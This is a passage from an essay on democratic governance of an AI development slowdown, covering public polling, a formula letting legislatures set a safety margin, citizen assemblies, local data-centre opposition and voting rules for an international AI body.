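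Opinion polls give experts some support. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. But a poll isn't enough to set a threshold. A 2025 open letter, which CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* says had over 50,000 signatories, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The quoted demand does not specify how to measure buy-in.

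One solution is to separate the estimate from the choice. In the earlier calculation of when a slowdown has to begin, scientists and policy researchers can estimate all four quantities. The public or its representatives could then choose an extra margin, m, so that the slowdown begins at

D − (g × L) − e − m

If the experts' figure were 70 per cent and a cautious legislature chose a margin of 10 points, the slowdown would start at 60 per cent. Voters could change that margin at the next election without questioning anyone's measurements.

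Britain went further after the Warnock report. The chair of the authority that licenses embryo research can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of the other members may come from those professions. The specialists explain what is possible but can't outvote everyone else. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for trade unions, patients' groups and consumer organisations.

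Another option is to choose ordinary people by lottery and give them time to hear the evidence. France did this in 2019 with 150 citizens, who spent months on proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. Many members felt cheated. An assembly on AI would need a promise that a government could keep, such as a parliamentary vote on each recommendation by a fixed date.

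People who live near data centres already have some power, because companies usually need local permission to build. The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects in the first three months of 2026. In *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with concern about AI safety after the Hugging Face attack. This alliance is large, but it has the weakness that Stix and Maas warned about. A town that objects to noise and higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere, which would not slow the race. A joint body that wanted to keep such allies would have to work on their problems too.

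### Countries outside the United States and China

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would lose few sales in a slowdown. But a slowdown could delay their access to better medicines, and they would share in any AI disaster. The American and Chinese presidents nevertheless discussed AI in September without them. China has meanwhile promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which started on 29 July, the day after the employees' statement. Smaller countries may soon have to choose between a group led by Washington and one led by Beijing.

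The UN's scientific panel draws its 40 members from 37 countries, but it can't decide anything. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol offers a stronger model. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither can overrule the other. An AI body could give the same protection to countries with and without frontier developers. But either group could also block a decision, so if the body needed to react to an incident within hours, it would have to leave that to its technical staff.

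The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a rule out of generosity, but some other countries have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Any agreement that relies on counting chips will need these governments' help, and they could ask for a vote in return.
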